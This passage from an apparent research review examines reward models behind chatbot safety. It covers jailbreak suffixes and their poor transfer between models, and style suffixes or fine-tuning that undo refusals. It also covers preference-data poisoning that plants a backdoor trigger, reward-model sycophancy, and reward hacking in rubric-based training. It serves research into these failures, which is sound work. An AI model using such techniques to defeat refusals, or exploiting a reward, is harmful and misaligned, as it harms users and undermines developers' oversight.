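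Llama 2 7B Chat may be a real example. Xie and colleagues found that its reward gaps stayed positive for all the test requests, even with suffixes added. Yet about 5 of the 104 requests got past its refusals on the first attempt, and about 11 within ten attempts. The example isn't conclusive, because they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase such as "Sorry" as a success. The gap also compares only two replies, and the policy could have written a different harmful one.

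The gap also depends on the choice of reference model. Xie and colleagues used the pretrained Llama 2 7B as the reference for all their target policies, including a Mistral chatbot, which has a different base model. When they replaced it with the much smaller TinyLlama, the attack on Llama 2 7B Chat succeeded just as often within ten attempts, though never on the first. They conclude that the reference model need not be the true one. This is fair for finding suffixes, but not for interpreting the gap. If a policy's log-odds are −2, a reference model with log-odds of −8 gives a gap of +6, while one with log-odds of −1 gives a gap of −1, so the same policy can lead to different conclusions about the reward.

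A policy's visible behaviour usually shows only whether its log-odds are above or below zero. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) measured how far above zero they are in four open chatbots that refused all 100 harmful requests in a benchmark when they always chose the most probable next token. For each request, the researchers followed the likely alternative continuations, used a classifier to judge which ones led to harmful responses, and added up the probabilities of those. The total was 0.4% for each of two Qwen chatbots and 21.1% for a Mistral chatbot. These are lower limits, because the method leaves out improbable continuations.

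If those were the figures for a single request, the log-odds against a harmful reply would be about 5.5 for Qwen and 1.3 for Mistral. The most effective of 18 known jailbreak templates raised the harmful probability to about 91% for the Qwen chatbots and 78% for Mistral, so the templates moved Qwen's log-odds much further, although a much smaller shift should have been enough to jailbreak Mistral. Working out whether the templates changed the reference model's odds or the reward gap requires the reference model's probabilities as well as the policy's.

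### Keeping improbable tokens from dominating

Implicit rewards have another weakness when researchers use them to search a whole vocabulary. Suppose the reference model gives a junk token a probability of one in a trillion and the policy gives it one in a billion, for a log-ratio of 6.9. If the two models give the word "Freedom" probabilities of 20% and 60%, the log-ratio is only 1.1. The junk token ranks far above "Freedom", even though both models would almost never write it.

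In 2026, Christian and colleagues solved this by weighting the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. For a token with probability $p$ under one model and $q$ under the other, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

"Freedom" now scores 0.44 and the junk token about 3 × 10⁻⁹. On this same score, "Freedom" and "Love" were at opposite ends in the comparison of Llama with Gemma.

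To test the score, Christian and colleagues changed a model and checked whether the score could detect the change. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer 36 versions of the question about the greatest thing ever with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". On nine other versions of the question, the fine-tuned model always answered with one of those words. They then compared it with the original model using eight candidate formulas. A formula passed if its ten highest-scoring tokens were exactly the ten words.

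When the questions used the same chat template as the fine-tuning, the mixture-weighted log-ratio and three other formulas passed, but the plain log-ratio did not. Without that template, the mixture-weighted version tied for best with a formula that weights by the fine-tuned model's probability alone. The mixture was chosen because swapping the two models reverses its ranking. Among the lists of words about moral values that were scored, only the words on the boosted list scored above zero.

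This was a fairly easy test, since 50 passes over 360 examples is heavy training for such a small change. It also involved no reward model. The score recovered the change in the model's answers, whatever had caused it.

The mixture weighting works better for one-word answers than for jailbreaks. A reply of 50 tokens that each have a probability of 80% has a total probability of about one in 70,000, and longer replies are far less probable, so the scores of whole replies would depend mostly on their length. The reward gap avoids the junk problem in another way, by comparing sensible replies that the researcher has chosen.

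### Suffixes that carry an answering style

A jailbreak suffix may work even if the reward contains no mistake about harm. The suffix may make the policy answer in a certain style, and some styles may rule out a refusal. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Unleashing the Unseen*, drawing on the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial images exploit real patterns in data.

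They collected 1,000 harmless requests and had a chatbot write harmless answers, either as poems or point by point. For each style, they searched for a single suffix that made a policy more likely to give those answers. The search involved no harmful text. They then added the suffix to 500 new harmless requests, to see whether it produced the style, and to 520 harmful ones, to see whether the policy complied. GPT-4 judged the results.

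The researchers searched for suffixes made of ordinary tokens and for embedding suffixes. An embedding suffix is a set of lists of numbers that they feed directly into the network in place of tokens, so no user could type it.

| Suffix | Llama 2 7B: harmless answers in the style | Llama 2 7B: harmful requests answered | Mistral 7B: harmless answers in the style | Mistral 7B: harmful requests answered |
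|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, tokens | 88.4% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Point by point, tokens | 87.0% | 67.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Poem, embedding | 96.4% | 3.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| Point by point, embedding | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

On Llama 2, the two token suffixes produced their styles equally reliably, but only the point-by-point suffix undid refusals. An unusual style is therefore not enough to undo refusals, and something about answering in points matters. Perhaps having to begin with a list item makes it hard to begin with an apology. The one-character change to chat templates described earlier seems to have worked similarly, by making replies more likely to open with a list than with a refusal.

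In terms of the identity, this explanation suggests that the suffix changes the reference model's odds, since any language model about to write a list will probably fill it with what the user asked for. But the reward gap might change too. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested strongly preferred structured answers, and if Llama 2's reward model had the same preference, a point-by-point reply could have gained reward whatever its content. Distinguishing these possibilities would require calculating both terms with and without the suffix.

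Fine-tuning on a style can also remove refusals, without any suffix. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,000 harmless examples in the point-by-point style, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from zero to 72.7%. It answered 4.9% after fine-tuning on the same number of poems, and 0.5% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen harmless examples. The training didn't reward harmful content, but the model's implicit reward for harmful replies, measured against the original GPT-4o, must have risen sharply.

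The style explanation covers only some suffixes. Zhao and colleagues also searched for suffixes in the usual way, by making harmful replies more probable, and then added them to harmless requests. Several produced a recognisable style, such as answers written like BASIC programs or answers with heavy repetition. The graders saw the expected style in 54% to 63% of the answers. Other suffixes had no effect on style that the researchers could recognise. Those suffixes may exploit a pattern that people can't see, or no pattern at all.

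### Prompts that the reward model never scored

A policy may also generalise badly where its reward model would not. The reward model scores the policy's replies to only a limited set of prompts during training, so the policy's behaviour on other prompts depends on how its own network extends what it learned. Xie and colleagues attribute misspecification partly to rewards that fail to generalise to unfamiliar prompts, but we can't tell from an implicit reward whether the reward model or the policy failed to generalise.

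Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained an ordinary reward model and a DPO policy on the same preference data. They then compared how often the reward model and the policy's implicit reward picked the response labeled as better. They did this with three language models of two to seven billion parameters and three training datasets.

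On new pairs from the same source as the training data, the implicit reward and the reward model did equally well, with the reward model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On pairs from other sources, the reward model was ahead in more than 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case. Each scorer then labeled new data for two more rounds of DPO. Answers from the policy trained on the reward model's labels beat GPT-4's 13.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the policy trained on the implicit reward's labels.

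A policy can therefore fail to reflect a preference on unfamiliar text where a reward model trained on the same data still captures it. The effect is small, though, and the unfamiliar text consisted of ordinary prompts and answers. Jailbreak suffixes are far stranger, and the reward model might do no better on them than the policy.

### Suffixes that work on other models

If jailbreak suffixes exploited patterns common to preference data or to the web text used in pretraining, a suffix made for one policy should often work on another. The paper that introduced GCG reported that suffixes transfer well. Meade, Patel and Reddy repeated the experiment with a wider range of models in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* and found that transfer was poor and inconsistent.

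The researchers tested 13 open chatbots. Six, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had safety training with RLHF or DPO. If the other seven had learned to refuse, it was only from examples of good answers. The researchers ran the search three times for each model or group of models they attacked, for up to 24 hours per run. They measured how much each suffix raised the share of 25 harmful requests that a model answered harmfully.

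Suffixes made for the Vicuna and Guanaco chatbots worked on some other chatbots that had learned from examples, but on average they had almost no effect on any of the six preference-trained models. Suffixes made for Llama 2 7B Chat failed on Llama 2 13B Chat, and vice versa. Two other suffix-search methods gave similar results. Meade and colleagues did find strong transfer on the models used in the earlier paper that claimed it, so they attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of models.

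Preference-trained models were also harder to attack directly. After 100 search steps, suffixes had no effect on Llama 2 7B Chat or Starling, but they had raised the share of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points for the models trained on examples. A full search against Llama 2 13B Chat raised that share by only four points on average. Several of the models trained on examples had seemed almost as safe as Llama 2 Chat when given harmful requests without a suffix.

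It is unclear whether preference training itself causes this robustness, because several of the preference-trained models had also gone through extensive red-teaming. In the only comparison that held the base model and the data constant, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama-type model twice, once with DPO and once with supervised fine-tuning. The DPO version was just as easy to attack. They suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for DPO to work properly.

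The poor transfer of suffixes between models suggests that many of them exploit features of one network. This fits the idea that each policy generalises in its own way to strange prompts. Reward models could also be responsible, because developers train against different ones, and each could have its own errors.

It also doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, who searched for a new suffix for each policy. The point-by-point style undid refusals on Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna and Mistral, so policies may share a weakness to a style even when different text triggers it.

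Some suffixes do transfer to other models. Xie and colleagues found that within ten attempts, readable suffixes made for Vicuna 7B got past GPT-3.5's refusals on every test request. Meade and colleagues found transfer to GPT-3.5 but little to GPT-4. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, so it may share some habits with OpenAI's models.

### Scoring the jailbroken exchange

The reward model from training could largely settle whether a jailbreak comes from a flaw in the reward or from the policy's failure to follow it. A researcher would use the reward model to score two replies to the request with the suffix, the harmful reply that the policy gave and the refusal that it gave without the suffix. If the refusal scores clearly higher, the reward ranked the replies correctly and the policy didn't follow it.

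If the harmful reply scores higher, the reward model is wrong about this prompt. That error may still not have caused the jailbreak, because the reward model may never have scored a similar prompt during training. The researcher could test this by training the policy further on requests with suffixes, against the same reward model. If the policy learned to refuse them, the original training had not covered such prompts. If it complied even more readily, the reward would be at fault.

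No published study appears to have done this for a suffix found by search, but two have done something similar. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, wrapped harmful requests in three popular jailbreak prompts and checked whether public reward models then preferred harmful answers to refusals. These reward models had no connection to the policies the prompts were written to attack, so the test can't show what caused any particular jailbreak.

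Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in the standard way, and its accuracy on safety questions fell from 84.6% to 75.3% across all the benchmark's edits. Simple paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, more than the other edits did on average, so the model's errors on safety questions are not specific to jailbreaks.

Rando and Tramèr tested the reward models they had used to train their policies, though with a planted trigger instead of a suffix found by search. They used public data in which people had marked the more harmless of two responses, and varied the share of examples they poisoned. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the seven-billion-parameter reward model preferred the more harmless response. The last column shows whether a policy trained with one pass of reinforcement learning complied with harmful requests containing the trigger.

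| Poisoned share of the data | Reward model accuracy without the trigger | Reward model accuracy with the trigger | Policy complied when the trigger was present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 examples, reduced the reward model's accuracy with the trigger to 42.5%. An unpoisoned reward model scored about 73% with or without the trigger. But the policies kept refusing until 5% of the data was poisoned. The reward models at 4% and 5% were almost equally inaccurate, but only the policy at 5% had the backdoor.

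A badly wrong reward doesn't always produce a policy that misbehaves. Rando and Tramèr reused the poisoned prompts in reinforcement learning, so the policy trained on the trigger only as often as it appeared in the data. With a second pass of reinforcement learning, the backdoor also appeared at a 3% poisoning rate, though more weakly than after one pass at 5%. The backdoor therefore depended on how often the policy trained on triggered prompts as well as on how the reward model scored them.

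These results separate the reward's errors from the policy's, but only for a fault that the researchers planted and training covered. The reward models also scored pairs from the test data rather than the policies' own replies. Rando and Tramèr released poisoned reward models together with the policies trained against them, so other researchers could search for an ordinary jailbreak suffix against one of these policies and score the resulting exchange with the reward model used to train that policy.

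## From scores to internal representations

If a reward model scores a harmful reply above a refusal, its ranking is wrong, but the two scores don't show what inside the network produced the ranking. Researchers often describe quirks as though they had looked inside, for example by writing that a reward model has learned a length feature. The reasoning usually runs like this:

1. The score changes when a researcher adds feature F to a response.
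2. Nothing else about the response changed.
3. So the network represents F, meaning that something in its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) tracks F.
4. The network uses this representation to compute the score.

Anyone who can run the reward model can check the change in score. The other steps are harder to check.

### What else the edit changed

Reward models penalise hedging heavily. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions from four benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and measured how often each model scored the correct answer above a wrong one. They then added a phrase of doubt to the correct answer only, so that "The answer is 12" became "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12". Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average.

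The models may represent uncertainty and penalise it, but the edit also made the response longer, introduced a first-person speaker and moved the answer away from the start. A control phrase of the same length that expresses no doubt, such as "I've worked through this, and I think the answer is 12", would help to separate these explanations.

The problem is worse when a language model does the editing. Wang and colleagues used three editing models, which helps guard against the habits of any one editor but not against side effects common to all of them, such as the extra words needed to add a section of notes. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a complete separation between the intended change and its side effects.

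Even a clean edit can fit several descriptions. Triple spacing raised the Skywork model's score, but the model may be responding to wide gaps, to rare whitespace tokens, or to more tokens per word. Testing only one edit can't show which description is right, but the descriptions make different predictions about other edits. For example, tabs between words would also create wide gaps, but with different tokens.

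### Different networks behind the same scores

Suppose someone knew the score of every possible text. That would still not determine what happens inside the network. The head computes $r = w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the final hidden representation, $w$ is the head's list of weights and $b$ is a constant. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$w^\top h = (A^{-\top} w)^\top (A h),$$

so a network that produced $Ah$ instead of $h$, with its head's weights adjusted to match, would give every text the same score. Every direction in its final representation could be different. This is only a change of coordinates, but networks can differ in more substantial ways too. One might track length and subtract points for it, while another responds to filler phrases. Their scores would be similar as long as the long answers were also the padded ones.

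Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the internals of two real reward models with eight billion parameters each, an earlier Skywork model and ArmoRM. ArmoRM scores a response on 19 separate objectives and combines the scores with weights that depend on the prompt. Both models correctly ranked about 94% of a set of simple test pairs. To see where in the network each preference formed, Nadaf applied the head's weights to the hidden representation after every layer and recorded where the gap between the two responses reached half its final size. In the Skywork model, this happened about 90% of the way through the network for all four kinds of pair tested. In ArmoRM, it happened between 64% and 78% of the way through on average, and varied much more from pair to pair.

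A weakness of the method is that the head was not trained to read the earlier layers. Still, the comparison suggests that two reward models can agree on which answers are better but reach that judgement in different ways.

### What preferences leave open

Preference data do not fully determine a reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a source of data as a function that takes the true reward and returns observations. No amount of data from that source can distinguish between reward functions that would produce the same observations. This ambiguity is harmless if all of these functions lead to the same result in the intended use, for example the same trained policy.

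Their theorems cover tasks with many steps. In the simpler case of one prompt and one response, unlimited comparisons from judges who follow the Bradley–Terry formula determine the reward except for the free constant for each prompt. The theorems also leave the reward completely undetermined for responses that the judges' comparisons cannot cover. In practice, these include gibberish. People rarely compare two strings of code fragments, so the score for one depends mostly on how the network extrapolates.

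Judges who make mistakes can reveal more about the spacing between rewards than judges who never do. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 in one world, and 10, 1 and 0 in another. A judge who always picks the better answer makes the same choices in both worlds. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry formula picks the best answer over the middle one 73% of the time in the first world and 99.99% of the time in the second, so the error rate shows how far apart the rewards are. This depends on the exact pattern of errors, and Skalse and colleagues caution that other kinds of noise may not reveal the spacing. Real raters follow the formula only roughly, so the spacing between a reward model's scores is less trustworthy than their order.

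The spacing matters for training, however. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that multiplying all rewards by $c$ has the same effect on a policy as dividing the KL coefficient $\beta$ by $c$. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore produce different policies. In the earlier example of two equally likely answers with rewards of 1 and 0, tripling the rewards at $\beta = 1$ raises the better answer's share from 73% to 95%.

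These ambiguities affect how researchers should interpret an edit. When they edit the response, the free constant cancels, but a change of half a point means little unless they know how widely the model's scores usually vary. When they edit the prompt, the constant may change too, so a higher score for the same response is not evidence of a preference. They have to check whether the gap between two responses changed.

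Scores alone can show that a reward model makes a mistake, since one bad answer that outscores a good one is enough. They can also show that a particular edit changes the score, or that two reward models differ. The difference is clearest when the models rank the same two responses in opposite orders, because no shift or rescaling can undo that. Scores can't show which mechanism is responsible, or that a model has no other quirks. Wang and colleagues found candidate quirks in only seven of their 20 topics and concluded that they had probably not found them all.

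### Removing a direction from the activations

To test claims about internals, Fein and colleagues changed the activations directly. They built a linear probe, a direction in the activations that tracks a feature, using a simple method called difference of means:

1. Collect texts with the feature and matching texts without it.
2. Run the reward model on each text and record the hidden representation at the last token, just before the head.
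3. Average the representations of each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1.

If $h_i^+$ are the $n_+$ representations with the feature and $h_j^-$ the $n_-$ without it, the probe is

$$p = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^+ - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j h_j^-.$$

To remove the feature, they subtract from each new representation the part that lies along $p$, and let the head score what is left:

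$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

The strength $\alpha$ was 1 in nearly all the experiments. Before removing several directions at once, the researchers made them perpendicular to one another.

Because the head is a weighted sum, the effect on the score is easy to work out:

$$r(h_{\text{null}}) = r(h) - \alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p).$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this is the same as removing the component along $p$ from the head's weights. The edit leaves every earlier layer unchanged and affects only how the head computes the score from the final representation.

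It also follows that removing the probe direction always closes the average score gap between the two sets of texts used to build the probe. Suppose representations consist of just two numbers. Padded answers average (4, 2), concise ones average (2, 2), and the head's weights are (−0.5, 1). The padded answers score 0 on average and the concise ones 1. The probe direction is (1, 0), and after its removal both sets average 2. This would happen with any two sets of texts, even if they were sorted at random, so the evidence has to come from texts not used to build the probe.

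### Length, hedging and position

The length probe came from the padded and concise mathematics answers described earlier, and the test again measured how often a correct answer beat a wrong one. The hedging probe compared the same answers with and without the phrase of doubt. The table gives the results for both.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins | Padded, after removal | Accuracy lost to hedging, in points | Lost to hedging, after removal |
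|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, from DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork, from Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI, from Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork, from Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The OpenAssistant model, from 2023, has the familiar bias toward long answers. It did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length and scored 84% on padded ones because they were longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias, so padding a correct answer made it more likely to lose to a wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and overcorrected. Removing the direction closed most of the gap in three of the newer models, but the change in the Llama-based Skywork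 model was not statistically significant. A small language model wrote the padded answers and may have introduced errors, which would justify part of the original penalty.

Removing the length probe's direction had a similar effect on other text. On RewardBench 2, it cut the OpenAssistant model's correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. With the newer models, it slightly raised the scores of long responses, as expected if these models had been penalising length.

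Removing the hedging direction stopped the general penalty on hedged answers. A model still usually scored the direct version higher when it could identify the correct answer without hedging, but it usually scored the hedged version higher when it couldn't. The rest of the representation therefore seems to contain some information about whether the model is right, which the penalty had hidden.

A related experiment shows that such a direction can also contain useful information. Fein and colleagues attached the label "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured the correlation between the label each model scored highest and whether the model had picked the right answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Qwen3 8B-based Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model. Removing them at half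 strength left the Llama-based model's correlation unchanged.

Position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list, was the least consistent of the three. The OpenAssistant model favoured the last option. In mathematics, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the four positions was 27.7 points, which fell to 4.3 after removal. The newer models tended to favour the first option in a running list, but their bias was smaller. In multiple-choice tests, the Llama-based Skywork model showed almost no change.

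The edits had little effect on accuracy. The average on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before them and between 69.3% and 70.1% after. However, the statistical test was lenient, checking only that any loss was below five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the scale of the scores. Removing the hedging direction left the Qwen3 8B-based model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 almost unchanged (85.4% before, 86.0% after), but the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank from 10.7 to 7.6. If all the gaps shrank in that proportion, training a policy against the edited model would be like raising $\beta$ by 40%.

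### Agreement with the user

The same method failed on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to each question and kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the five models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time.

Researchers trained a probe on answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't, then removed the feature it detected from the models' internal representations. Harmful agreement fell in many cases, but useful agreement fell with it. On a set of reasoning tasks, the rate at which the Qwen3 8B-based Skywork model accepted wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. On questions it got wrong by itself, the rate at which it accepted correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. The AllenAI model did worse. In mathematics, its acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6%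 to 88.7%, while its acceptance of correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

When a reward model can't work out the answer, it is reasonable for it to treat the user's suggestion as evidence. Agreement with a mistaken user may then look much the same in its activations as agreement with a correct one. Fein and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier to tell the two apart. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, ranged from 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For telling padded answers from concise ones, the AUC ranged from 0.84 to 1.00.

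They therefore sort biases into low-complexity ones, which one direction mostly captures, and high-complexity ones, which include sycophancy and sensitivity to the style of particular language models. They present this as a description of which biases respond to a simple fix, not as a claim about how the network stores them. The sycophancy result fits that caution, since agreement may well have its own direction, but one that serves a good purpose as well as a bad one.

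### A bias removed or a bias moved

A direction that passes all these tests may still cause problems in training. Lamparth and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, trained a small Llama chatbot against a Skywork reward model and subtracted up to 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the chatbot also expressed more confidence in its answers, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Chatbots trained without the penalty showed neither change. Answers with fewer hedges are shorter, and reward models tend to score them higher, so a length penalty can easily push a policy towards overconfidence.

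This correction was a penalty on length, but the same lesson applies to edits to activations. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always show what a correction will do in training, even if the researchers know the true reward of every response. Their proof varies only the reference model and keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same, so the test results are identical in every case. Yet depending on the reference model, the trained policy may improve, improve while picking up another bias, get worse because a new bias has replaced the old one, or get worse because the correction went too far. This can happen because the correction was calibrated only on the test responses, which differ from the policy's own responses.

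They recommend training or selecting with the corrected reward model and then measuring several features of the resulting answers, at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough information to rule out a replacement bias. They checked the length probe this way by having each edited reward model pick the best of 64 answers. For four of the five reward models, the edited model's picks beat the unedited model's. For the AllenAI model, the edited model's picks won only 46% of the time.

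Editing activations also doesn't fix quirks that nobody has thought of. As *BiasReducer* (2026) notes, existing editing methods apply a fixed correction to a bias that someone has specified in advance.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is meant to find features without being told what to look for. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of only a few of them:

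$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + c.$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, $f_i$ is its strength for the current text, and $c$ is a constant. For any given text, $f_i$ is zero for most directions. At the last layer, each active direction adds about $f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$ to the score, so the score splits into a short list of contributions. People then name each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

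In 2024, two researchers applied this to six layers of an open preference model (another name for a reward model) with about seven billion parameters, using 32,000 features for each layer. They estimated how much each feature affected the score on 2,000 preference pairs, then removed the 300 features with the largest estimated effects one at a time to measure their effects exactly. Features for admitting ignorance, repeating text and including web links lowered the score, while features for exchanging thanks and conceding that the user was right raised it. Removing the feature for "I don't know" raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02.

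The researchers then tested the feature labels by writing new text. When they added an exchange of thanks to the correct answer to a question about the capital of France, the score rose as predicted. Conceding an error raised the score on several unrelated questions. Features that seemed to respond to famous names and film titles looked important, but adding such names didn't raise the score as expected. Removing the features for thanks didn't always cancel the whole gain, so other parts of the network must have contributed.

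The bias against links plausibly comes from the training data. Among the pairs that the examples came from, 940 had a link only in the rejected response and 199 only in the preferred response.

Later work uses such dictionaries in several ways. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features whose activations differ most between preferred and rejected responses to safety prompts, and uses GPT-4o to identify which of them concern safety. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) and *SparseRM* (2025) build new reward models whose scores come from dictionary features. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function and splits its scores into features to look for reward hacking. The method has a mixed record of discovering quirks. Wang and colleagues tried to find undesirable features that raise the score, and found this less fruitful than searching over text, though they think it deserves more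 study.

The most detailed test so far concerns formatting. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers both with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, and without it. They picked the ten dictionary features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, and set them to zero while the reward model scored new answers. They also tried a cruder edit, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations from every response's activations. The table shows the accuracy of an earlier Skywork model on a benchmark that varies which answer has the better formatting.

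| Edit | Correct answer has better formatting | Same formatting | Wrong answer has better formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Subtract the average difference | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |
| Switch off ten features | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |

Switching off the features reduced the formatting bias and barely affected comparisons between equally formatted answers. Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points when the wrong answer had better formatting. The subtraction reversed the bias and made the model worse at judging answers.

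Sun and colleagues' comparison doesn't support their conclusion that effective correction requires a sparse dictionary, because they subtracted the same vector from every response's activations, whether or not the response contained formatting. Subtracting it just before the head would lower all scores by the same amount and leave the rankings unchanged. Subtracting it in an earlier layer means the later layers must process activations that never occurred in training. Fein and colleagues' projection removes only as much of the direction as each response contains, and it kept accuracy nearly constant, though for different biases.

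Their transfer experiment applied the ten features found in the Skywork model to five other reward models with the same base model. Accuracy rose in all five when the wrong answer had better formatting, so all five seem to represent formatting in a similar way. But in one of them, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2% when the correct answer had the better formatting. That model apparently relied on the same features much more heavily. Knowing that a reward model represents a feature therefore doesn't show how much the feature affects its score.

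### When internal evidence misleads

There is good evidence that looking inside a reward model is no more reliable than looking at its scores. The score is an exact sum of contributions from the network's components, but the largest contributors do not necessarily affect it most. Nadaf tested this by swapping each component's activations between the preferred and the rejected response and measuring the change in score. Across the 64 components of the Skywork model, the rank correlation between a component's contribution and its effect averaged −0.26, and for ArmoRM it was −0.03. On one Skywork example, the last layers contributed most, but swapping the first layers had by far the largest effect, because everything later depends on them. The experiment used only one pair of responses for each of three kinds of judgement, so the exact figures mean little, but a component's contribution was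 clearly a poor guide to its effect in these cases.

Named directions can mislead in a similar way. Nadaf built directions for six concepts and added them to the Skywork model's activations. The confidence direction raised the score, and the hedging direction raised it almost as much. The agreement direction raised it most, although the same model strongly penalised sycophantic answers when tested on actual text, with only two pairs of answers. Because directions for opposite concepts both raised the score, they probably share something other than the concepts they are named after, such as a general difference between the two sets of texts from which Nadaf built them.

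The score also rose in a straight line as Nadaf added more of each direction. The head is a weighted sum, so adding any direction just before it changes the score in a straight line, whether or not the model represents the concept linearly. As expected from a weighted sum, the slope was nearly proportional to the direction's alignment with the head's weights across all six concepts.

A direction that researchers can remove need not be a concept that the network uses. The length probe, for example, captures everything that distinguished padded from concise mathematics answers on average, which may include extra connecting phrases and repeated explanations. To test on general instructions, Fein and colleagues built a new length probe from answers to such instructions. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) instead selects individual neurons whose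 activity correlates with a known bias and cancels their effect. If removing a direction, cancelling neurons and switching off dictionary features can all reduce a bias, success with one of these methods doesn't show that researchers have found the units the network computes with.

Intervention is still better evidence than correlation because it shows that the score depends on what was changed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes feature steering as controlled damage to a model, but notes that a causal effect offers some assurance that a feature's label is not just an artefact of one unusual dataset. The assurance is stronger when the label predicts something new. If a direction tracks hedging, it should respond to doubt expressed in another language or without any of the usual phrases, but not to confident answers of the same length. Removing it from the activations should change the scores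 of hedged answers but not of others. An incorrect label would probably fail at least one of these tests.

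## Tests on models with planted biases

Researchers do not have a complete list of a natural reward model's quirks, so they can count the ones a search finds but not the ones it misses. If they plant 50 biases in a model and a search finds 20, they know it found 40% of the planted biases.

Two tests of this kind, described earlier, each checked for one known change. In one, the reward gap exposed a planted backdoor, and in the other, a weighted log-ratio recovered ten words that fine-tuning had boosted. Larger tests examine whether training exploits a planted bias and whether an auditor who knows nothing about the bias can find it.

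### A judge with a known bias

In rubric-based training, a language-model judge takes the place of the reward model and scores each answer against a written list of criteria. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL in which they control what is wrong with the judge. Two judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B, read every answer. The first scores it against the rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second checks only whether the answer has one chosen feature. The policy's reward is

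$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not.

Because the researchers record both parts of the reward, they can see how much of it comes from the planted bias. The average difference between the biased and clean scores is half the share of answers with the feature, so a difference of 0.1 means that one answer in five earned the bonus. A sign of exploitation is that the biased score keeps rising while the clean score stalls or falls. Wang, Hao and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the first training step at which both the average difference and the share of top-scoring answers that had the feature passed set thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

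The tests used four planted biases, one at a time, in each of two tasks: following detailed instructions and answering medical questions. The policy was Qwen3-4B. The lexical bias favoured certain words or stock phrases, the format bias favoured a rigid three-part structure, the tone bias favoured warm closing phrases, and the self-praise bias favoured any statement that the answer was good.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began |
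|---|---|---|---|
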